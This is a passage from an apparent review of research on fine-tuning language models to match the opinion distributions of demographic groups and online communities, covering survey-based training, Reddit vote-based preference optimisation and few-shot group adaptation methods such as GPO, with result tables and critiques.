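A trained model might get closer to every group just by answering more like people in general. To check, Suh and colleagues prompted the model with one group's label and measured how far its answers were from another group's real answers. If the model follows the label, the distance should be larger for pairs of groups that are less alike.

The test covered six levels of education, only two of which were in the training data. People disagree more when their levels of education are further apart. The trained model showed a similar pattern, but the untrained one didn't. The same was true for age, party and ideology. This is good evidence that the label has an effect, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from the label.

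In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that does allow an estimate. They trained seven models on how people in 46 countries answered the World Values Survey, also using forward KL and adapters. They then tested each model twice, once with the right country in the prompt and once with a random country. The scores below are averages over five test sets, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

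| Model | Prompted, right country | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Llama3-8B base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 |

For Llama3-8B-Instruct, about 82% of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Across the seven models, the share ranged from 47% to 90%. Most of what these models learned was therefore how to spread their answers as people do, and a smaller part was how countries differ. The base model, which already spread its answers fairly well, had less of the first kind of learning to do. The calculation somewhat understates the value of the label, because a randomly chosen country may resemble the right one. (The paper's text says that a wrong country lowered the trained models' scores by 16.7% on average, but its table shows falls of only about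 2% to 5%.)

Llama3-8B-Instruct had more trouble with new questions than with new countries. It scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions for countries outside the training set, but about 0.78 on new questions. This gap is unsurprising, since the training data already included dozens of other countries' answers to the familiar questions. Fine-tuning also raised the model's score on Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, which it had never seen, from 0.617 to 0.767 for a sample of ten countries.

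Cao and colleagues tried four loss functions, and all of them beat prompting. Forward KL worked best and the Wasserstein distance worst. The models' answers still varied less between countries than people's answers do, and the researchers caution against using such models in place of surveys.

### Training on only a few groups

SubPOP trains on 22 groups at once, whereas Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained only on the groups that a model represented worst. They used the World Values Survey to define 63 groups by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. Each model answered one question, "How important is God in your life?", 100 times per group on a scale from 1 to 10.

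For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the five worst groups were all American. The researchers trained an adapter on those groups' most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. Training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The distance on the God question then fell for all five groups, by 16.8% on average. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education level, it fell from 0.365 to 0.289.

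But the adapter raised the model's answers for nearly everyone. This also helped the Slovak groups, whose average answer of 6.4 is close to the American 6.7. The Chinese average is 2.8, and 20 of the 23 Chinese groups ended up further from the model's answers, with the distance growing by 50% on average. The five worst-represented groups were now all older Chinese people. The average change across the 58 groups outside the training set was not statistically significant, so an overall score would have hidden the worse results for Chinese groups.

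Czolgowski and Iyasele take the improvement as a sign that the adapter learned transferable cultural patterns. The Chinese results suggest a simpler explanation, that it learned to pick higher numbers. That shortcut would help little on SubPOP, where groups that disagree answer the same questions and a model can fit their different answers only by using the group label.

The same procedure failed for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model whose five worst groups were Chinese. Training on them increased the distance for four of the five and left the other almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that the model was too small or that its earlier post-training interfered, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell. All these results also come from a single question. *Population Fidelity* (2026), which scores how well models reproduce the pattern of differences among social groups, used four questions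 and found that the effects of training varied a lot between them. Training for German culture improved 8 of 12 comparisons on happiness but only 3 on social trust, and no model improved on all four.

### Results from newer models

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested four small models, including two from the Qwen3.5 family, on three large surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. For the made-up group above, this probability is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.32. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people in the same demographic group, for three of the four models.

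After roughly 3,000 training examples, each one person's answer to one question, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from the human level. For example, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started near the human level, rose to 2.2 times that level on the General Social Survey early in training, and then came back down.

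The researchers also prove that the model's matching probability differs from the group's by at most the square root of the forward KL. This difference is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of *pairs* of answers, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most the square root of half the forward KL for pairs. The forward KL for a pair is twice that for a single answer, so this bound equals the square root of the single-answer KL. If the forward KL is 0.01, for example, the matching probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

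A good match requires the right amount of disagreement, but a model can have the right amount and still match the group badly. In the made-up example, the prompted model's matching probability is 0.30, very close to the group's 0.32, yet the model gives the highest probability to the answer that the group chooses least.

It is less clear whether survey training still beats prompting with the best current models. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained an open-weight model of a few tens of billions of parameters on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. The model is given the national result for a question and predicts how a group's result differs from it. This task is easier than SubPOP's, and repeating the national figure already gives a total variation distance of 0.056 on held-out questions. A statistical model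 that adds each group's usual difference gets 0.051, and the trained language model gets 0.045.

Imam then gave the same information, with a few examples, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On new releases of surveys that the trained model had been trained on, the three models were nearly tied, at 0.061 to 0.062. On new questions, the trained model scored 0.047 and the two Claude models did better, at 0.037 and 0.033. Imam runs the company that sells the trained model and has not released its weights or data, so nobody else can reproduce the results, though he has little reason to invent one in which his own product does worse.

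*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered test from November, reports similarly mixed results. Fine-tuned models were no better than a prompted one at ranking the average answers, but they were better at ranking how much the answers varied, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.43. The largest errors came on questions about specific local conditions, such as whether people know their neighbours by name.

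### From survey answers to conversation

The main limitation of all this work is that predicting survey answers doesn't show that a model's open-ended conversation changes in the same way. SubPOP's training adjusts the probabilities of a few answer letters after a fixed prompt, so a model could learn that 60% of a group would choose option B and still write the same essay on the subject as before. Cao and colleagues describe their models as useful only for predicting answers to a given survey question.

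There is some evidence that a model can get better at stating a group's percentages while getting worse at producing free-text interview answers that add up to those percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* compares the post-trained and base versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on both tasks. The post-trained version had a lower error when stating percentages (0.185 compared with 0.223) but a much higher error when producing interview answers (0.427 compared with 0.274). Neither version had any survey training, so these results don't show how survey training affects the two abilities.

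Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested survey training on a different task, judging whether texts were offensive by a given culture's standards. They trained a separate adapter on World Values Survey data for each of ten cultures. The average score rose from 23.8 to 27.2 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 30.0 to 28.0 for the instruction-tuned version. A culture's own adapter was often not the best one for its texts. Part of the base model's improvement seems to have come from giving fewer unusable answers, which has little to do with culture.

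Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) found more transfer in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, though they used artificial ratings rather than a real group's answers. They trained three models to give the lowest rating to statements expressing one value, such as security or achievement, while leaving their ratings for other values alone. They then asked the models to judge who was in the wrong in personal conflicts described on Reddit. The models averaged 5, 11 and 19 points on a score for movement in the expected direction. For security, Qwen3-8B moved by 61 points. For conformity, all three models moved slightly the wrong way, even though their survey ratings had changed as intended. The models were also still choosing among three fixed labels, which is quite different from having a conversation.

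## What does a model learn from a community's own posts and votes?

Survey answers show which option people pick, but not how they would argue for it. In online communities, people write out their arguments, and in many they also vote on them. Reddit, for example, has thousands of discussion forums called *subreddits*, each with its own subject, rules and moderators, where users comment on posts and vote the comments up or down. A model can learn what a community writes through fine-tuning on its text, or what it rewards through preference training on its votes.

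### From partisan tweets to "Ask" forums

*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the idea, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on about 4.7 million tweets by Democrats and another copy on as many by Republicans. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most probable next word was "hero" (10.4%) and the Republican model's was "liar" (3.0%).

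To turn such text into an opinion, the researchers had each model complete a prompt 1,000 times, scored every completion as negative, neutral or positive, and averaged the scores. They did this for 30 public figures and social groups, then checked whether the two models' averages matched a national survey from April 2020 on which party's supporters felt warmer toward each one. With the best prompt, they matched 97% of the time. A larger GPT-3 model, prompted to answer as a Democrat or a Republican, matched 93% of the time, or about one fewer of the 30. Averaging the sentiment of the tweets that mention each name also matched 93% of the time. About two thirds of the fine-tuned models' completions appeared word for word in the training tweets, so the models were partly repeating those tweets.

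In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) trained models for 11 groups on 13 subreddits such as r/AskAGerman and r/AskConservatives. Anyone can ask a question in these forums, but the rules allow only members of the named group to answer. Each training example pairs a post's title with one of its most upvoted direct replies. The researchers removed texts of more than 75 words, replies that quoted other comments, and comments by people who had posted in several related forums, such as both r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. They aimed for 20,000 examples per group but got only 11,000 from the German forum.

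They then trained a separate Llama 2 13B adapter for each group, putting the subreddit's name before both the question and the answer. They had first tried fine-tuning all the weights of a smaller model, with a different prompt for each group, but judged that separate adapters kept the groups more distinct.

The adapters give different answers. When asked for two reputable television news channels, the German adapter named ZDF and ARD, and the American one named CNN and Fox News. But the researchers chose between versions mostly by reading answers to their own list of questions, and they didn't compare the answers with a survey. Reading the answers is also error-prone. On stricter gun laws, the paper's summary records a "no" for old people, but that adapter's full answer begins "Yes, because". The adapter for women answered the gun question as if it were an Australian with children, which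 shows how a model trained for one attribute picks up other attributes of the people who wrote the popular replies.

### Combining several community models

An operator can also leave the main model unchanged and let it consult smaller ones. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, trained six adapters for Mistral-7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and social media. Each of the resulting community models comments on the user's question, and a larger model then uses the comments in a way that depends on the aim:

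- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all the comments in one response.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested group and answers with that comment in its input.
- For distributional pluralism, it computes its answer probabilities once for each comment. The system then averages the results, with weights such as each party's share of registered voters.

On OpinionQA, the steerable version with the chat model of Llama-2-13B matched groups' modal answers 50.8% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative. With ChatGPT, the figures were 56.4% and 53.1%. The relative improvement was largest for political parties, which makes sense because the researchers had chosen the training text by political leaning. On an international survey, the distance between the model's answers and people's answers fell by 26% for the United States but by only 9%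 for Nigeria. Adding a seventh model, trained on descriptions of African or Asian culture, brought the answers closer to those of people in countries on that continent without retraining anything else.

The system has to run every community model for each question. The larger model's final responses reflected only about half of the comments, and about a third of the sentences in those responses had no basis in any comment.

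### Turning upvotes into preference pairs

*COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses both popular and unpopular replies, unlike fine-tuning on popular replies alone. Its method, community preference optimization, treats a Reddit post as the prompt and the direct comments on it as possible responses.

The first step is to choose the pairs of comments. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so a higher score may only reflect an earlier start. Kumar and colleagues therefore count one comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and got more upvotes. For example, a comment posted at 11:00 with 100 upvotes is preferred to one posted at 9:00 with 40. If the scores were reversed, the two comments would not form a pair. The preferred comment also needs at least twice as many upvotes as the other, and each thread contributes at most five pairs. Other filters remove posts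 that aren't questions and pairs whose comments differ greatly in length.

The second step is to put the subreddit's name in front of the post. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to write the preferred comments, and DPO then trains it on the pairs. The DPO loss stays the same, except that every probability depends on the subreddit r as well as the post x, so π(y | x) becomes π(y | r, x). The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who is judging, and the subreddit's name supplies one. The model can then learn to prefer comment A in r/AskALiberal and comment B in r/Conservative for the same question.

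The dataset, ComPRed, has 1,371,271 training pairs from 187 subreddits in five domains. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with adapters on each domain. They also trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name, to see how much the name helps predict which comment got more upvotes. The last two columns of the table show how often GPT-4, used as a judge, predicted that one response would get more upvotes than another in the given subreddit.

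| Domain | Training pairs | Reward accuracy, no name | Reward accuracy, with name | ComPO beats DPO without names | Wrong name beats right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 232,306 | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 160,854 | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 28,645 | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 242,485 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 706,981 | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

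Giving the model the community's name raised reward accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, but it made more difference to the responses the model wrote. When the researchers replaced the right name with that of a random subreddit from the same domain, the responses lost more often than they won in all five domains, most clearly in politics. The model therefore uses the name, though responses written with the wrong name still won more than 40% of comparisons. In four of the domains, supervised fine-tuning with the name won only 50% to 52% of comparisons against fine-tuning without it, so the name seems to help mainly in the preference training.

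Human judges gave similar results. Kumar and colleagues recruited Reddit users who resembled the members of eight subreddits, such as women for r/AskWomen, and asked which response would get more upvotes there. The judges chose the ComPO response 46.5% of the time and the ordinary DPO response 37.1%. The figures for r/Conservative were 50.6% and 27.6%. When a user there asked for accurate news sources, the DPO model recommended CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC, while the ComPO model suggested *National Review* and Fox News. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, and most of them weren't regular users of the subreddit they judged.

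The comparison also gives ComPO an advantage, because the ordinary DPO model had no information about which subreddit it was answering for. The researchers report that naming the subreddit in the other models' prompts didn't help in early tests and sometimes made the text less fluent. They didn't compare ComPO with a stronger model prompted with the community's name.

### How much of a vote is specific to the community?

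The community's name probably adds so little to reward accuracy because the post often reveals the community already. Kumar and colleagues found that ComPO's advantage was smaller when a classifier could easily guess the subreddit from the post. Another likely reason is that some comments would do well in almost any community.

A more recent benchmark, *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), supports both explanations. It tests whether models can tell comments in the top 5% of a subreddit's scores from those in the bottom 70%, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. It measures the probability that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5. Separate classifiers for each community averaged 0.74, but a single classifier trained on all 15 reached 0.73. Giving two fine-tuned language models the community's name and description improved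 their results by only 0.01. Adding the comment that the user was replying to improved them by another 0.05.

Training still worked much better than prompting. The fine-tuned models, with about four billion parameters, reached 0.70 and 0.71 with all this context, while the best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, reached at most 0.57. With a plain prompt, the models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had rated highly. They often rejected short, funny or profane comments as low-effort. The test includes none of the leading models of late 2026, and the comments date from 2016 and 2017.

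### Learning from what a community accepts

Some communities have no usable votes, or discuss subjects so sensitive that asking people to rate responses could do harm. For these communities, *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) builds preference pairs from the replies that a community has let stand. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a new post, the method finds the most similar earlier posts (150 in the main tests) and the replies they received. It compares two candidate responses, labels the one in a denser cluster of those replies as preferred, and trains the model on these pairs with DPO.

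When tested against votes on seven subreddits, this rule picked the higher-voted reply 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on people's votes. Gerard and Volkova then applied it to eating-disorder support communities and Russian-language groups that document conflict. Language models used as judges preferred the resulting responses to those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same text in 54% to 58% of comparisons.

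In the check against votes, the pool of earlier replies included unpopular ones, so the rule measures how typical a reply is more than how much the community likes it. A well-liked reply that dissents from the usual view would tend to score badly. The method also reproduces harmful norms, a particular risk in forums about eating disorders, and the researchers advise against using it as a general way to align models.

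### Who does a subreddit stand for?

A model trained on r/AskAGerman is named after a nation of more than 80 million people, but Haller and colleagues acknowledge that its answers represent Germans who post on that subreddit. The subreddit's rule also covers only who may answer, so outsiders can vote, and their votes help decide which answers become training data.

Selecting people with clear identities makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out many of the people in the middle, which can also make groups look further apart than they are. Jiang and colleagues counted a Twitter user as a Democrat only if the person followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as a Republican only if the person followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats. Only about 24% of the roughly one million users in their sample met either condition. OpinionGPT removes people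 who post in both liberal and conservative forums, which probably has a similar effect.

Votes are also an uncertain guide to opinion. People can upvote a comment because it is funny or informative without agreeing with it. Goyal and colleagues warn that scores also depend on a comment's visibility, its timing, and people's tendency to upvote what is already popular. ComPO's rule about posting times addresses only some of these problems. Gerard and Volkova stress that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent, that people who only read or have left the community aren't counted, and that organised voting can distort the result.

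Even accurate vote counts wouldn't give an opinion distribution, because one person can upvote several comments that disagree. Reddit's public data also give only each comment's net score, not its separate upvotes and downvotes. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gives the example of a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes and another with 100 and 95. Both have a score of 5, but the second is far more divisive. *CommunityBench* estimates the hidden counts from the share of upvotes on the whole post, while ComPO treats each community as having a single preference. Learning only from the winning comments is similar to training on a group's most common answer, which did little to close the opinion gap in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Community votes are therefore better suited to steerable pluralism than to distributional pluralism.

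A subreddit is also only one way to define a community. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) grouped 301,429 Reddit users in five ways, including by subreddit, by similarity of writing and by who replies to whom. They trained an adapter on each grouping and used a classifier to predict which of ten communities a generated text was meant for. The subreddit grouping produced the most recognisable text, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.13 for the grouping by writing (chance is about 0.10). But its text was also the least like real comments, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.21 for the grouping by writing, on a measure where higher is better. The adapter may have exaggerated what sets each subreddit apart, much as prompted models exaggerate demographic differences, though the classifier could also have recognised some communities by topic alone.

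For reasons like these, Wu and Bodhwani distinguish online communities from measured populations. A community may reflect shared practices and norms, or just who chose to join. A model trained on a community can represent it well without representing the demographic group it is named after.

### What community data offer that surveys lack

For some uses, the community itself is the right group to model. A model that drafts replies for a support forum should reflect what the forum's members find appropriate, and a national survey of similar people wouldn't help much with that. Posts also show how people express a view. Two communities could support the same measure, one with sarcasm and the other with resignation, and a survey would record the same answer for both.

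*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested whether prompted models can reproduce such reactions, using comments from 207 subreddits on 2,166 news articles from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Naming the subreddit made Gemini 3.1 Pro much better at reproducing how communities differ in their overall attitudes. For individual articles, it raised the share of reactions with the right attitude (positive, negative or mixed) only from 59% to 63%. For the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share fell from 63% to 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got better at ranking posts by how positively people had reacted, with the correlation rising from 0.13 to 0.34. The study tested only prompting, so it remains unclear whether training on a community's posts would do better.

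Scale is another advantage. SubPOP depends on professional surveys, while ComPRed's 1.37 million pairs come from conversations people were having anyway. Lin and Wei's benchmark covers 6,919 subreddits, far more groups than any opinion survey reports on. The best of their 17 prompted models picked a community's preferred comment about 40% of the time, usually from four options. The prompted models did worst on the smallest communities, which also have the least text to train on. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Lin and Wei's community data predicted individuals' survey answers better than prompting did, which suggests that some of what a model learns from communities carries over to surveys.

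## Can a model learn a new group's opinions from a handful of answers?

Many groups are too small, or too rarely surveyed, to supply the thousands of answers or votes that fine-tuning needs. A tenants' association might agree to answer only 15 questions. But opinions on different questions are related, so someone who knew how dozens of other groups had answered a survey could use the association's 15 answers to make a fair guess at its answers to the rest. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a small model to make such guesses.

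Their method, GPO, lies between prompting and training. The small model is trained once, on groups whose answers are already available. To adapt it to a new group at inference, the operator puts the group's known answers into its input, without changing any weights. GPO doesn't need a name for the group, whereas Suh and colleagues' adapter needs a label but can handle unseen groups without example answers.

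### How GPO works

GPO keeps the language model fixed and uses it only to turn text into numbers. It joins a survey question and one of its options into a single text, runs the language model on it, and averages the vectors the model computes for the tokens. This average is x, and the share of the group that chose the option is y. A question with four options gives four pairs of x and y. The x values are the same for every group, so GPO computes them once and stores them.

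A separate transformer (the kind of network that language models use), with only six layers, then learns to fill in missing shares. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Split its pairs at random into m *context* pairs and the remaining *target* pairs, keeping all the options of a question on the same side.
3. Give the transformer the context pairs with their shares, and the targets with a zero in place of each share.
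4. Compare its predictions for the targets with the true shares, and adjust its weights.

If the group has n pairs, the loss is

loss = −E[ Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, x₁, y₁, …, xₘ, yₘ) ]

The sum runs over the targets, from i = m + 1 to n, and E is the average over training groups and values of m. Minimising the loss makes the hidden shares as probable as possible given the visible ones. Because the group and the split vary during training, the transformer has to learn how answers to some questions predict answers to others. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. For a new group, the known answers are the context, and a final step rescales the predicted shares for each question to sum to one.

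Ordinary transformers add a positional encoding to each token to mark its place in the sequence, because word order matters in text. A set of survey answers has no meaningful order, so GPO drops these encodings, following *Transformer Neural Processes* (Nguyen and Grover, 2022). Without positions, the transformer couldn't match each share to its option, so GPO joins each x and y into one token. It also masks the targets from one another, so context pairs can draw on each other but each target can draw only on the context. The prediction for one question therefore doesn't depend on which other questions the operator asks.

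Zhao, Dang and Grover compared this design with a standard transformer that tracks the order of its inputs and predicts the targets one after another. Their design scored 0.018 to 0.038 higher on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

### A small case by hand

In a made-up example, three of a group's answers are known and one is missing. To keep the arithmetic short, the example's module has a single attention step. It scores each known question's relevance to the missing one, exponentiates the scores, rescales them into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the known shares.

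| Question | Score | Weight | Group A in favour | Group B in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter fuel-efficiency rules (known) | 2 | 0.67 | 30% | 80% |
| A carbon tax (known) | 1 | 0.24 | 20% | 70% |
| Longer library hours (known) | 0 | 0.09 | 70% | 70% |
| Subsidies for electric buses (predicted) | – | – | 31% | 77% |

For group A, the prediction is 0.67 × 30 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 70, or about 31%. A plain average of the three answers would give 40%, because it counts library hours as much as fuel rules. The weights are the same for both groups, and only the answers differ. The order of the questions doesn't affect the sum.

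If group A were a training group and its true share were 25%, the training step would move some weight toward the carbon tax. Over many groups, the weights would settle at values that predict well for most of them. A weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the known answers, but the real module has several layers and can combine answers in more complicated ways. It can also learn how people typically answer a particular question, which matters for interpreting the results.

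### The 2023 experiments

The researchers tested GPO on the 500-question version of OpinionQA, with 22 American groups, and on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 international survey questions, with 14 countries. They trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the others. Two models from 2023, Alpaca-7B and the chat version of Llama2-13B, produced the vectors and were the base models for the methods compared with GPO. The methods that learned from a new group's answers got 15 example questions per group with Alpaca and 20 with Llama2.

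| Method | Learns from other groups? | What happens for a new group |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the prompt | No | The prompt names the group |
| Few-shot prompt | No | The known answers go into the prompt |
| Fine-tuning per group | No | An adapter trains on the known answers |
| Reward model per group | No | A scoring model trains on the known answers |
| In-context fine-tuning | Yes | The known answers go into the prompt |
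| GPO | Yes | The known answers go into the attached module |

GPO scored highest with both models on both surveys. Its average similarity was 7.1% higher than the next best method's on OpinionQA and 8.4% higher on GlobalOpinionQA. These percentages make the improvement look smaller than it is. A rise from 0.87 to 0.93, for example, is about 7%, but it cuts the distance from the group (1 minus the similarity) nearly in half. With Alpaca's vectors, GPO's similarity on OpinionQA rose from 0.920 to 0.926 to 0.946 as the share of groups used for training grew, so the distance fell from 0.080 to 0.054.

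*In-context fine-tuning* is the method most similar to GPO. It trains the language model itself on prompts that contain a group's answer percentages for several questions, followed by a new question. The model can then adapt to an unseen group from its prompt alone. This method came second on OpinionQA, but it took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO, and prompt length limits how many examples it can use. GPO mostly avoids this limit by compressing each question and option into one vector. Without the extra training, models given the same examples in the prompt matched the group's OpinionQA answers less closely than models given no information about the group. The researchers suspect this was because the models' training text contained nothing like these lists of percentages.

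Giving GPO a description of the group didn't help either. With the largest training set, it lowered the similarity from 0.946 to 0.926. The small module had trained on fewer than 20 such descriptions and had no general knowledge for interpreting a new one.

The experiments' main weakness is that they held out groups but, as far as the paper describes, not questions. If so, the module had already seen how other groups answered every test question. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, new groups were much easier to predict on questions the model had seen in training. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, guessing the training groups' average answer, which might do well on OpinionQA because American groups often answer alike. GPO's lead over in-context fine-tuning is good evidence for its design, since both methods learned from other groups' answers, but its lead over the per-group methods,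 which didn't have those answers, partly reflects the extra information. GPO's distances can't be compared directly with those of SubPOP's models, which had to predict answers to questions they had never seen.

### Why a reward model for each group did worse

Fine-tuning the language model separately for each group improved on prompting, but training a reward model for each group did worse than fine-tuning. The reward model was the same language model with a new output layer, trained to predict the share for each option. The researchers suggest that it overfitted, matching the few examples without learning anything that applied to other questions.

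This is plausible because Alpaca-7B represents a text with 4,096 numbers, so a linear output layer has about that many weights to set, while fifteen questions with four options each supply only 60 shares. Many different settings of the weights fit all 60 shares perfectly but give different predictions for other questions. Fine-tuning has a better starting point because the language model's probabilities for the answer letters are already a rough guess at what people think, and training only has to adjust them.

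This ranking applies to small samples. In a test on Nigeria, both per-group methods kept improving as the number of examples grew, while GPO was already improving with fewer than ten. The researchers also tested predictions for individuals, using 100 people from each of 15 surveys. Training separately for each person takes so much compute that they ran the per-person methods on only one survey. GPO predicted individuals' answers best across the 15 topics.

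### Training the language model itself to adapt

*Spectrum Tuning* applies the same principle to a whole language model and to a much wider range of data. Its training set combines more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, ratings and random draws from numerical distributions. A typical sequence gives a description of the task, then one person's answers in random order. The model is trained to predict only the answers. For the first answer, it has only the description, so its best prediction matches the distribution of people's answers. For each later answer, it can also use the earlier ones as evidence about this particular person. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to rely on the earlier answers.

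The researchers trained three base models and tested them on data sources they had left out of training. The first three columns of figures show how often each model picked a person's actual answer in the World Values Survey after seeing between one and 21 of that person's other answers. The last three show the Jensen-Shannon divergence from human answers on GlobalOpinionQA with no examples, where lower is better.

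| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Accuracy, Spectrum | Divergence, base | Divergence, instruction-tuned | Divergence, Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Spectrum Tuning clearly beats ordinary instruction tuning here, but its advantage over the base model is small. Base models already have much of the ability it offers, though a Spectrum model also follows a description. Spectrum models put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers in these tests, compared with only about half for base models.

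In 76 comparisons of how well models adapt to examples in general, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. One possible reason is that instruction tuning gives models expectations too strong for a few examples to override.

The loss of steerability may be easy to reverse. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) started with models that were hard to steer to one side of an issue or trait because fine-tuning had pushed them toward the other. Further training on recognition questions alone brought steerability back to 95%. The models still defaulted to the trained side, scoring 90% on the paper's measure of how far the default had collapsed onto it.

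Training in advance may also be unnecessary for some models. *COLD-Steer* (2026) uses ten examples from a group to adjust the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-chat while it runs, without changing its weights. One of its two variants brought the model's answers closer to those of OpinionQA groups, but the other was largely ineffective, and the researchers don't know why. Larger models might need only a prompt. In Imam's comparison, a prompted Claude Opus 5.5 did better on new questions than a specially trained model. Nobody has compared GPO with a model that strong.

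### Federated versions

GPO needs many groups' answers in one place, which some groups may not want to allow. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) adapts it to *federated learning*, in which each group keeps its own data. Each group trains a copy of the GPO module on its answers and sends only the module's weights to a server. The server averages these weights, counting groups with more data more heavily, and sends the result back for another round of training.

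On Pew's international surveys, the federated module scored about 4% higher than ordinary GPO on groups left out of training. The researchers report that it converged 46% faster, after 634 rounds instead of 1,180 passes. But each round contains six passes over a group's data, so it needed about 3,800 passes per group, more than three times as many as ordinary GPO. The extra training may explain some of the higher score. The researchers acknowledge that sharing weights instead of answers doesn't guarantee privacy, since an attacker can sometimes infer data from weights. The test also used national percentages that are already public.

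The same researchers then used these predictors to train a language model, first in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) and then in *APPA* (2026). A shared model predicts the answer percentages for a survey question. Each group's predictor, now fixed, rewards the model for coming close to the predictor's estimate for that group, and the server combines the rewards. The 2025 paper's prompt refers to "a typical group" without naming one, so the model learns a single compromise rather than adapting to any group.

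*APPA* reports up to 28% better alignment for the worst-served group than simply averaging the rewards. However, both papers score the finished model against the predictors' estimates, not the survey answers. If a predictor is wrong about its group, the model learns the error and gets a good score for it.

### Which examples help

A handful of answers is useful only if it distinguishes the group from others. Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, work this out for a simple case. Half of the users always choose the more helpful of two responses, and the other half always choose the more honest one. After seeing one choice, an ideal observer guesses a user's type wrongly with probability

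error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

where ρ is the correlation between how helpful and how honest responses are. If helpful responses are always the dishonest ones (ρ = −1), the error is zero. If the two qualities are unrelated, it is 25%, and if they always go together, it is 50%, no better than a coin toss. In the same way, a question that every group answers alike reveals nothing about which group is answering. GPO draws its examples at random, although OpinionQA's 500 questions are ones on which groups often disagree. Choosing the most divisive questions for a new group might reduce the number it has to answer.

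The new group also has to resemble the training groups in some way. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a GPT-2 model trained on simulated people to infer a person's preferences from a series of choices between two options. The model correctly predicted 92.5% of choices for new people of the types in its training data and 69.4% for people of a different type. When the examples also included how long each choice took, which indicates how strong the preference was, the figures were 90.5% and 87.5%.

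The researchers also prove that a simplified transformer, with a single attention layer of a restricted form, can't always learn unfamiliar tastes from either/or choices alone, however many it is given. They present this as a fundamental limit of such data, but the proof depends on the simplified network. With enough varied choices, different tastes produce different patterns of answers, which a deeper network could in principle learn to tell apart. GPO's data are also richer, because a group's percentages show the strength of a preference as well as its direction. OpinionQA's 22 groups all come from one American panel and overlap heavily, though, so that experiment is a weak test of how GPO would handle an unusual group.

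### From multiple choice to longer text

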